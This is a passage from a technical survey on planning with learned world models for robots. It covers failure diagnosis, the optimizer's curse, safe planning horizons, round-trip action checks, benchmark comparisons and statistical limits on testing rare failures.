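The 76% depends on subgoals from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot at work wouldn't have. Several systems try to generate them. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a second model that predicts in larger time steps, searches with it for a coarse path, and gives the ordinary planner the first state on that path as a target. This method needs up to three times less computation for planning. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that an unconstrained coarse search over LeWorldModel chose large steps that scored well but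 produced poor subgoals. When the search was kept close to steps from the training data, the two-level planner beat the ordinary one by 11.3% at medium distances and 14.7% at the longest on Push-T. *FF-JEPA* (2026) skips the coarse search and predicts the next subgoals from successful demonstrations, so it doesn't need an image of the goal.

A policy can also propose the action sequences. Alrasheed and colleagues had a vision-language-action policy suggest eight sequences at each step, then used a world model to select the one whose predicted result was closest to the next subgoal. These subgoals also came from demonstrations. This selection raised the success rate from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. On seven tasks with room for improvement, selecting with the world model produced 82% of the gain from selecting with the real simulator. On slightly altered tasks, success rose from 25%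 to 49%, but with new objects or motions it stayed near zero because none of the eight suggestions was any good.

### Sorting failures into search and scoring

A perfect model doesn't guarantee a good plan, even when the goal is reachable. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned predictor with the real environment, kept the same search and scoring method, and found that success barely improved overall and fell on one task. The remaining failures occurred because the search never tried a plan that worked.

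*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple test for whether a planner's search or its scoring caused a failure. After the planner fails a task with a known solution, it scores that solution. If the solution scores better than every plan the planner tried, the search missed it. If a failed plan scores at least as well, the scoring is at fault, because either the prediction or the distance measure is wrong.

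On Push-T, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 were search failures. On Metaworld, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. The distance used for scoring separated Metaworld successes from failures well when applied to actual outcomes (0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but was roughly at chance when applied to predicted ones (0.54). The model's bad predictions therefore caused the scoring failures, rather than the distance measure.

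The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Quadrupling the number of plans per round raised DINO-WM's successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 of 96, but its successes on Metaworld went from 45 to 43 of 112. More search can even favour plans that the model overrates. Starting the search from similar demonstrations raised the Push-T figure to 80. On new Metaworld tasks, letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87 of 168, while averaging the 30 nearest demonstrations without using the model solved 127. Averaging did badly where the path had to be precise. It solved only 3 of 64 problems on Wall because the demonstrations went through the door at different times.

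The cause of failure can change even when the task stays the same. When Jia and colleagues stored the predictor of DINO-WM at 6-bit precision, the share of scoring failures on a set of Push-T tasks rose from 22% to 80%. Zhang and Li found the distance poor on Push-T even when it was applied to real outcomes. This seems at odds with Jia and colleagues' result for Push-T, but the two papers tested the score differently. Zhang and Li used it to rank similar candidates from the end of a small search, while Jia and colleagues used it to tell a complete solution from failed plans. A score can pass the second, easier test and still be too coarse to compare plans over the last few millimetres.

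A builder of the delivery robot can run the same checks in the yard. The builder can first check that the rollout is long enough to reach the gate, since a good route may otherwise score badly. Someone then drives a good route by remote control, and the planner scores those commands. If they score better than the robot's own plan, the search needs more samples, a tree or a better starting point. If they score worse, the builder scores the camera image from the end of each drive instead of the predicted embedding. The predictor needs work if the good route now scores better, and the scoring method needs work if it still scores worse. A run without replanning then shows how much the robot relies on correcting itself, which it may not be able to do on a wet bridge.

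## Guarding against plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner that compares many plans tends to pick one that scores well because the model overestimates it. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. It can happen with a fairly good model, even one whose errors average out to zero, and a longer search can make the choice worse.

### Why the winning plan looks better than it is

Suppose five routes across town all take 12 minutes, and the model's estimates are off by 0.9, −0.4, −1.6, 0.3 and 0.8 minutes. The errors sum to zero, but the planner picks the third route because its error makes it look fastest, at 10.4 minutes, and arrives 1.6 minutes later than predicted. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the chosen route's predicted time is too short by an average of 1.2 minutes with 5 routes, 2.5 with 100 and 3.8 with 9,000, the number of rollouts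 in a full CEM search.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. For N equally good plans whose estimated values have independent errors of standard deviation σ, Jia and colleagues estimate that the chosen plan is overrated by about σ√(2 ln N), which is slightly too high for the numbers above.

The curse does no damage here because every route is equally good, but it does when the worse plans also have larger errors. Suppose the planner knows that the road takes exactly 12 minutes. Some woodland paths take 15, but few recordings cover them, so the model's estimates for them have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. A single path looks faster than the road 16% of the time. With ten paths, at least one looks faster 82% of the time, and with a hundred it is almost certain. The expected regret rises from 0.5 minutes with one path to 2.5 with ten and 3 with a hundred, although the model's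 accuracy hasn't changed.

Jia and colleagues found this pattern on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They let DINO-WM choose from increasingly large subsets of the same 30 demonstrations. Having more demonstrations to choose from raised success from 47% to 63% on the tasks where the model ranked them most accurately, but lowered it from 42% to 32% on the tasks where it ranked them least accurately.

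An error that all plans share doesn't change their ranking, so overestimated returns alone are weak evidence that a planner is exploiting the model's mistakes. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return that several planners predicted with the return they received. Every planner overestimated its return by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 at the shortest horizon. The overestimates were expected because training had pushed the value estimate upwards. The comparison gave no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimizer exploited the model more than sampling alone.

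### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

The *simulation lemma* limits how wrong a model can be about a policy's total reward, given how wrong it is about single steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. For rewards between 0 and 1, the original version is

|V − V̂| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

Here V is the policy's real expected total, V̂ is the model's prediction and γ is the discount. ρ is the largest error in a single reward, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If the true chance of a fall is 0.10 and the model puts it at 0.02, the error at that step is 0.08. When the errors at each step are small, the error in the total is limited, but the limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

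The *effective horizon* h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. With exact rewards, the bound is δh(h − 1). For δ = 0.01 and h = 1,000 it comes to 9,990, which is useless because the total can't exceed 1,000. The original proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even after the sum has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. At least 99% of it survives each step, which leaves 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. Their bound, again with exact rewards, is

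|V − V̂| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

This gives 909 in the same example, and no tighter bound is possible. A planner that picks the policy that scores best in the model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the value of that policy and underestimate the value of the policy that is actually best.

A small error in the total can still put two policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that π has the higher expected total in the world and π′ has the higher expected total in the model. The footbridge model that puts the chance of a fall at 0.02 is exploitable because it ranks the bridge and the road in the wrong order.

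Reversals are unavoidable once the planner can choose from a rich enough set of policies. A policy can be written as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. For any policy, one direction of change in these probabilities raises the real total fastest, and one raises the predicted total fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one total and lowers the other, so the model ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order.

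The remaining possibility is that the two directions agree throughout some region. The total is a ratio of polynomials in the dial settings, so if the directions agree in even a small region, all policies rank in the same order in the model and in the world. Every other model is exploitable, apart from trivial cases in which all policies score the same. This is true even if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with almost no randomness.

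Many of these reversals are too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore ask when a model can reverse two policies by more than a tolerated amount ε, both in the world and in the model. Such a reversal requires an error of more than ε in the total of at least one of the two policies. Setting Lobel and Parr's bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the *safe horizon*:

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

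If the effective horizon is at most H, no reversal can be larger than ε. With ε = 1, the reward of one perfect step, the formula for H simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. An error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11, and reducing the error tenfold to 0.001 only about triples the horizon, to about 33.

The formula is exact for the worst case. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays on a bridge and can use either of two gaits. One never fails, and the other has a 1% chance of a fall at each step, after which the robot earns nothing. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe gait is worth 11 and the risky one 10. A model that swaps the gaits' fall risks is off by only 0.01 per step, but a planner that relies on it will choose the risky gait and lose exactly 1 in value.

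Most models don't make their largest error in the worst possible place. The formula uses the largest error over all states and actions, including those that no sensible plan would reach. It also ignores how far off a prediction is, so a model that always places the robot one millimetre from its actual position has an error of 1, the maximum, and a safe horizon of 2. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions. They don't establish what would guarantee safety for a planner that chooses from a short fixed list of policies, or how often an ordinary search will find a reversed pair.

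### Problems solved and then lost

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by executing a planner's current plan after every round of its search, each time from the same starting state. On Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door, CEM with DINO-WM reached the goal in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the 30 rounds, while the real cost rose after the eleventh.

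Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimized to make a classifier mislabel them. Attackers can also fool a world model with small changes to the camera image. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* that more robust encoders reduce this effect.

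The test covered thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. "Lost" is the share of problems that the planner solved in an earlier round but failed with its final plan. The last column shows results for the same planner with a remedy, the round-trip check, added.

| Model and task | Planner | Lost | Success | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
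| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
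| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Long searches are therefore not always harmful, so a builder has to measure the loss for each planner. Tian and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 problems.

The model's own outputs don't reveal which plans will fail. The predicted cost was scored on how well it separated failing plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where an arm moves a cube. Checking whether the predicted final state resembled the training data did no better, at 0.47 and 0.46. The search had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked like a normal arrival at the goal. Unusually large actions were a slightly better sign of failure on Wall,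 at 0.61, but not on Cube.

The heavy losses on Wall came from an inconsistency in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both scales, and its validation loss looked normal. CEM then found plans with oversized actions that exploited the conflict. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. Wall is thus an extreme case, but no such fault explains the losses on Cube, where nearly all the actions stayed within the range of the training data.

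### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check relies on a small second network that works in the opposite direction to the world model. It takes two consecutive states and estimates the actions that led from one to the other. Tian and colleagues train it on real recordings, then apply it to the states that the world model predicts for each candidate plan. If the estimate differs from the planned actions, the plan gets a penalty:

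new cost = predicted cost + β × (scaling factor) × (planned actions − actions read back)²

The scaling factor keeps the two terms comparable within each round, and the builder sets β. Suppose a plan's actions add up to 10 units of movement, but the predicted states show a change that took only 5 units in the recordings. The difference of 5 counts against the plan, even if the model predicts that the plan will end exactly at the goal.

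These models predict one state for every five actions, so the network can estimate only the sum of the five. An agent that moves 1 unit five times can end up in the same place as one that moves 5 units at once and then waits, and the states before and after don't show which happened. A version that estimated each action separately gave large penalties even to good plans.

The check adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time and leaves the world model unchanged. These are the success rates of CEM's final plan with various remedies:

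| Remedy | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% | 64% |
| Three times as many plans per round | 45% | 59% |
| Limit actions to the range of the training data | 52% | 61% |
| Stop at the best round | 56% | 68% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% | not tested |
| Read back each action | 64% | 71% |
| Read back the sum of five actions | 76% | 79% |
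| Retrain on corrected positions | 82% | not tested |

Stopping early requires nothing extra, but the builder has to know which round is best, and the figures in the table come from using the test problems themselves to choose that round. Even with the best round, stopping early only avoids later damage, while the check lets the search keep improving.

Replanning hides much of the problem on Wall. The released procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, and by its second plan, CEM succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised the success rate from 70% to 81% with replanning. The check didn't significantly help the six planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and several of them scored lower with it, so it makes sense to run the test before adding the check.

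A check that compares predicted states with planned actions can catch a bad plan only if the two disagree. If a robot plans to cross a stream on wet planks that its model predicts are dry, the predicted movement matches the wheel commands. The plan passes the check, and the robot slides into the stream.

### Imagined grasps

Sommer and Schilling examined the failures of RP1, their learned planner, on the cube task and found that LeWorldModel was predicting grasps that didn't happen. The gripper missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. RP1 had learned to improve its plans inside this model, so it had learned to use the imagined grasps. A better search can't fix this, because the plan is good according to the model.

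They corrected the model with the planner's failures, much as Sutton's Dyna alternates between acting and learning. In each round, they ran the trained planner for 3,600 episodes and mixed the results half and half with the original expert recordings. They then fine-tuned the world model on the mixture, with a penalty for moving its embeddings far from the old ones, and retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. In the episodes that required action, RP1's success with PLDM rose from about 67% to 85%.

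The imagined grasps became much rarer but didn't disappear. More rounds don't always help. On the tasks used to choose between rounds, LeWorldModel did no better after a second round, while PLDM improved from 83% after the first to 90% after the second. The method also needs real failures. Thousands of missed grasps are easy to collect in simulation, but a delivery robot would have to fall off the bridge often enough for the model to learn about wet wood.

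### Keeping plans near known actions

A builder can also keep the search close to the model's training data instead of correcting the model. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a trained robot policy that the researchers could query but not change. When a monitor detects a loss of progress, the cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for a short correction. The search starts from the action the policy proposes and varies it mainly in ways that were common in recorded actions. The policy then takes over again.

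Across 3,000 simulated kitchen trials, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The corrections fixed 369 trials that the policy alone would have failed but ruined 102 that it would have completed. On four of the ten tasks, Crosby and colleagues also tried generic smooth noise, and success was 4.7 points lower than with variations drawn from the recordings. Even though those variations stayed close to the data, the model sometimes predicted that a grasp would succeed when it failed. On a task with a thin wine bottle, such errors occurred, the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over, and success fell by one point.

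When a real robot arm was used to open a lunchbox, the policy alone succeeded in 40% of 120 trials and the combined system in 60% of 50 trials. The monitor raised an alarm at least once in all 20 of the combined system's failures, so correction rather than detection limited the system.

How closely a plan should follow known actions depends on the quality of the model. Jia and colleagues tested this on Push-T by storing DINO-WM's predictor at lower and lower precision and comparing their two uses of demonstrations, starting a CEM search from them or averaging them without the model. The table gives problems solved out of 96:

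| Precision of the predictor | Search from demonstrations | Average of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 57 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 44 | 53 |
| 4 bits | 6 | 53 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 53 |

Ignoring a good model loses a third of the available successes, but when the model is bad, search moves away from a sensible plan even if it starts from one. Averaging requires dense demonstrations and a goal position for the hand. When the planner retrieved demonstrations without using that position, averaging solved 13 of the 168 new Metaworld tasks instead of 127.

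### Using the model as a judge

A planner can also generate plans by another method and use the model only to choose among them. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared generating plans with the model and using it only to choose among them, in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The existing planner adjusted its plans by following the model's gradient for up to 90 steps. In the first 10 steps, the real distance from the target fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it had risen to 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling.

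They then took eight candidate plans from each of three sources, executed them all from the same state, and repeated this at 300 states. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the model ordered the plans perfectly, and 0 would mean its order was no better than chance.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | Model picks the best of eight | Real distance after its pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
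| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Network trained to propose plans for a goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

A random pick would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time. The model therefore could not rank plans that a long search had optimized using the model, though it could rank plans from other sources. It ranked recorded actions most accurately, but those gave the worst results because nobody had chosen them to reach the goal.

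CriticJEPA uses the third source. A network learns from recordings which actions led from one state to another, then proposes many plans for the current goal. The world model predicts the result of each plan, and the planner chooses the one with the best predicted result. This raised success in the maze from 67.6% to 78.7% with about an eightieth of the computation. Adding five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal, raised success to 89.1%. In tests with one of the models, two such steps gave 94.7% and twenty gave 90.7%, so stopping early helps here too.

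The model helped in the maze, where executing a single proposal without it succeeded only 44.7% of the time. But on a cube task, a single proposal succeeded every time without the model, and the five gradient steps lowered success to 92% with one version of it. A model can also be unreliable for choosing among plans it did not help generate. When Jia and colleagues used DINO-WM to choose among 30 demonstrations, it solved 50% of new Metaworld tasks, against 45% for a random choice. In a simulated kitchen, a version trained on real-robot data solved 52%, against 56% for a random choice.

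## Testing whether a model is good enough to act on

A model that ranks one planner's proposals well can rank another's badly, so a builder has to test it on the decisions it will make. The test can go from cheap to expensive in four steps:

1. Measure the prediction error for each variable separately, at several numbers of steps ahead.
2. Have the model rank a few action sequences from one starting point, execute them all, and compare the ranking with the outcomes.
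3. Run the complete planner on its real task, with replanning.
4. Look for failures that are rare but costly.

For the delivery robot, the first step needs only recordings. It might show that after 20 steps the model still predicts the robot's position to within a few centimetres, but wrongly predicts that the wet planks are dry. The later steps need a yard, a footbridge and more time. Skipping them and choosing the model with the lowest average error often leads to the wrong choice.

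### Accurate models that plan badly

Training a model to predict the next state more accurately doesn't guarantee that a planner using it will choose better actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running cheetah. Models that were more accurate on recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward. On data that covered the full range of states, there was no clear relationship between accuracy and reward.

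They also took one good model of the cart and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its weights, to make the planner do worse without making the predictions worse. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, even though the model's accuracy on held-out data improved slightly.

In newer models, too, lower prediction error doesn't reliably mean better planning. In *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026), three training runs on Push-T ended with similar prediction losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of LeWorldModel whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better when the goal was near, but when the goal was far away, the two most accurate did worse than random actions. *How Latent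 Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) reports a change to a model of a two-jointed arm that raised its five-step error but improved its planning.

### Moving the error without changing its size

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested one explanation in *Not All Errors Matter*. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps on an eight-by-eight grid. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a blinking light and two objects that move at random.

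They started from the exact rules of this world and added noise to the predictions. By choosing which variables to disturb, they could move error from one place to another while keeping the total nearly fixed. They then compared the total with a *decision-relevant prediction error*, which is the average over a ten-step rollout of

Σⱼ wⱼ (predicted value of variable j − actual value)²

The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are zero for every variable that doesn't affect the decision. Equal weights on all twelve variables give the total error instead.

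| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant variables | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The exact rules still have some error because some objects move at random. The other two models differ by 1% in total error and by 60 percentage points in success. Across all 55 models in the study, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success.

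Small errors did no harm, even in the relevant variables. The planner rounds positions to whole cells, so success stayed at 97% with noise of a tenth of a cell per step. Success fell to 85% when the noise was a fifth of a cell.

These results come from favourable conditions, because the planner reads only the six relevant variables and noise in the others can't harm its planning. That noise could harm a planner that measures the distance between whole embeddings. The noise was also artificial in 48 of the 55 models. Among the seven trained networks, neither measure ranked the models usefully, and both correlations had the wrong sign, at +0.43. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. Its training had left out the irrelevant variables, and its rollouts drifted into states unlike any in its data.

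The measure also requires someone to know which variables matter. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data, without using the true answer, but the estimate put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Exact weights were unnecessary, since marking each variable as relevant or irrelevant worked just as well. But wrongly marking colour as relevant weakened the correlation on the artificial models from −0.98 to −0.45. This is a good reason to report the error for each variable separately, so that readers can exclude any they consider irrelevant.

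### Errors at the moment that counts

Even for a relevant variable, a low average error can hide a failure. Wang and colleagues trained one network on 12,000 random moves. Random moves rarely reach the key, so the training data contained few pickups. The network's average error on "carrying the key" was small because the agent usually isn't carrying it, and the network usually predicted that correctly. At the moment of pickup, the network predicted 0.19 when the correct value was 1. The door opens in the model only if this prediction is above 0.5, so no imagined plan got through the door, and the agent succeeded 0% of the time.

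The builder of the delivery robot should therefore list the events that determine whether a plan works, such as a wheel starting to slip, and measure the model's error only at those events. If the recordings contain three slips, the builder has three measurements, however many hours of driving the recordings cover.

*VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) also includes the planner in a test on recordings. Its score is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first compares the rollout error with the error that the task tolerates. It is 0.68 if the typical error is half the tolerance and 0.38 if the two are equal. The second is high if different actions lead to clearly different predictions. The third falls when a search inside the model finds plans with better predicted outcomes than expert actions known to reach the goal, a sign that the planner can exploit the model. In tests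 across several tasks, the rank correlation between this score and success was at least 0.75, which is high enough for choosing which models to try first.

A good score on recorded data isn't enough to skip testing a model with the real planner. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) examined models of a simulated spacecraft landing that became useless for planning as training continued. None of its statistics on recorded data revealed the problem, and some prediction errors were still falling. Recordings contain the states that earlier behaviour reached, while a planner may spend hundreds of steps in other states. The paper recommends a small number of runs with the real planner. Improving a model's score on recordings may also do little to improve planning. On three tasks in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), more varied actions improved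 the models' predictions of what different actions would do, but the full planner showed no clear gain.

### Scoring decisions

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a 2026 benchmark from an AI company, turns the ranking step into a multiple-choice exam. The model receives a short history of observations and five action sequences, four that look alike and one random. It predicts the total reward of each, and the highest prediction counts as its choice. Reka has already executed all five, so it can compute

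regret score = (best real reward − real reward of the choice) / (best real reward − real reward of the random sequence)

In one example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that chooses the sequence earning 272 scores (620 − 272) / (620 − 33), or 0.59. This is slightly worse than choosing blindly among the five, which would give 0.58 on average. The result can look better than it is because 1 on this scale is the score of the random sequence. The normalised regret that Zhang and Li used on executed plans avoids this confusion by setting a blind guess to 1.

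Reka also reports how far the predicted rewards are from the real ones, to expose models that chose well by luck. This can unfairly penalize a model that overestimates the rewards of all five sequences by the same amount, since it will still choose correctly every time. The benchmark covers more than 100 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot arms. Its leaderboard opened on July 28, 2026, but Reka's description gives no scores for individual models. Reka acknowledges that a single choice doesn't test how well a planner performs over a long run.

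The benchmark's first version measured how well a fixed policy performed in the real environment when it saw only the frames that the model predicted. A policy that normally scored 200 but scored 150 on predicted frames retained 75% of its performance. This tests whether predicted frames can replace real ones, but not whether the predictions help in choosing between plans.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested the complete loop. A vision-language model proposes several plans, a world model generates images of where each would lead, and the system picks a plan, executes it and starts again. These are the results without a world model and with the best one for each task:

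| Task | Without | With the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answer questions about a building (score out of 100) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Only some of these gains come from better planning. In the recognition and question tasks, the system also used the generated images as evidence for its answers. Finding the place in the photograph tests planning more directly, because the system used the images only to choose a route. The gain with the robot arm is about four episodes out of 200, which could easily be chance. When a weaker policy proposed the arm's movements, a world model raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the system performs without one.

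Closed-loop tests also need enough episodes. With 50 episodes and a true success rate of 92%, chance typically shifts the measured rate by about 4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues measured a success rate of 98% on Push-T with the usual set of 50 starting points and goals, and an average of 92% with three new sets.

### Where realism and usefulness disagree

Other benchmarks evaluate the generated video. *WorldModelBench*, for instance, scores whether a video follows its instructions and obeys physics. Such tests can detect when a model makes cups vanish, but they may not show whether the cup the robot pushes is the one that moves.

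*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on video quality and six of them as planners. The average of 16 video-quality measures had a correlation of 0.825 with human judgements but only 0.360 with success at planning, though the second figure is rough because so few models were tested as planners. In the planning tests, the model generated a video of the task and another network worked out the actions, so neither compared alternative plans. The best model averaged about 20% success across the two tasks, compared with 72% for an ordinary robot policy.

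The detailed scores help show where the rankings differ. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.79 for physically plausible contact between robot and objects, while CtrlWorld, a model built for robots, scored 0.62. But when Shang and colleagues compared the arm's path with the recorded one, Veo scored 0.12 and CtrlWorld 0.48. A video can be physically plausible throughout and still show a different movement from the one the arm made. That is a minor fault when judging a video, but it would lead a planner to score the wrong action.

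On the *World-in-World* leaderboard, NVIDIA's Cosmos similarly ranked twelfth at recognising objects, with 55.4% success, despite a higher image quality score (0.480) than the seven models just above it. Those seven led it by at most about 2 points on success, so their exact order means little. Further training had a clearer effect, raising the video generator Wan2.1 from 38.2% to 45.1% at finding the place shown in a photograph after it trained on recordings of actions and the views that followed. Zhang and colleagues found that models whose images matched the intended movement more closely tended to succeed more often. *GigaWorld-1* reaches a similar conclusion about models used to evaluate robot policies.

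### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the robot makes 300 independent crossings without a fall. If each crossing has a probability p of a fall, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level makes that chance 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So the test only rules out fall rates above about 1%, and 10,000 crossings a year could still bring 100 falls. In general, when every run succeeds, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 crossings without a fall, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. Tests alone therefore can't establish very low failure rates for a machine that has to be tested in real time.

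The number of runs a builder needs depends on the decision. With the costs used above, the bridge is the better route if p is below 0.07, and 42 crossings without a fall are enough to establish that. But a robot with a true fall rate of 0.02, which ought to pass, would do so only 43% of the time.
Allowing one fall in 66 crossings gives the same assurance, and this robot would pass 62% of the time. The builder has to fix the rule before starting, because a test that continues until the results look good no longer gives that assurance.

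Now suppose people walk under the bridge, so a fall is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes instead of 100. The bridge is then worth taking only if p is below 0.0007, and the builder needs about 4,280 crossings without a fall to test that. At ten crossings a day, the test takes about 14 months.

The bound also depends on the crossings being independent. If the 300 crossings were spread over 30 days, ten a day, and whether the robot would fall on a given day depended on the state of the planks, the builder has closer to 30 independent tests. The bound is then 9.5%, which is too high to choose the bridge even at the original costs.

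Deliberately testing dangerous conditions helps reveal rare failures. Suppose the planks are wet for 5% of crossings, and the robot falls in 10% of those but never on dry wood. The overall fall rate is 0.5%, so there is a 22% chance of seeing no falls in 300 ordinary crossings. Three hundred wet crossings would produce about 30 falls. The builder can then estimate the overall rate by multiplying the wet rate by 5%, provided the 5% is right and the dry crossings really are safe. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Searching in a simulator can suggest more, but finding no failures there puts an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator.

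The count of successful crossings also restarts after each repair. If the robot falls on crossing 250 and the builder retrains the model, the earlier 249 successes were made with the old model and don't count toward testing the new one.

### When to test again

A new task can turn a harmless error into a serious one. Wang and colleagues added a second goal to their grid and made the colour determine which goal was safe and which was a trap. They tested the same two models on the old and new tasks, one with noise on the colour and one with noise on the blinking light. Both succeeded 97% of the time on the old task. On the new one, the model with the noisy colour dropped to 82% while the other stayed at 97%, even though the model with the noisy colour had slightly lower total error.

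A model also needs retesting when the planner changes. In the same grid, errors in the relevant variables did more damage when the planner looked further ahead, because the noise had more steps to build up. More computation can also help. In *World-in-World*, increasing the average number of simulated futures per episode from 3 to 11 raised one model's score at recognising objects from 53.4% to 61.0%. Alrasheed and colleagues found that even a perfect simulator can fail when the target lies beyond the end of the rollout, so shortening the planning horizon can make a planner with a good model fail.

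Some of the old data may still be useful. If only the delivery desk moves, the builder can rescore the recorded outcomes of earlier drives for the new location and check the model's ranking again without sending the robot out. If the search method changes, it will propose plans that nobody has executed, so the robot has to drive them. If the robot gets new tyres, the old recordings no longer describe how it slides, so the builder has to start again from the first step.

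## Acting when the model is partial or uncertain

Even with a model that has passed its tests, the delivery robot can still face several possible outcomes for the same action, and how it should respond depends on the reason. A film of water on the planks that the camera can't detect is *hidden state*, which another sensor or a second look may reveal. A gust of wind that pushes the robot sideways on one crossing but not the next is *randomness*. More data won't remove it, so the robot has to leave room for it. If nobody has recorded a crossing in frost, the model's prediction for frost is a guess. This is *ignorance*, which recordings of frosty crossings would reduce. Researchers call randomness aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty.

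Hidden state is easy to mistake for randomness. When a robot tips an opaque bottle, rice spills if the bottle is full and nothing spills if it is empty. The outcome looks random in camera recordings because they don't show what is inside. Even a million more recordings would only confirm the odds of a spill, but the robot could predict the outcome by weighing the bottle first.

### Someone behind the door

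Suppose the robot has to push open a door, and the probability that a person is standing behind it is 0.10. A sensor detects people 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nobody is there. It detects nothing. Either someone is there and the sensor missed them, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020, or the doorway is empty and the sensor was right, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. So

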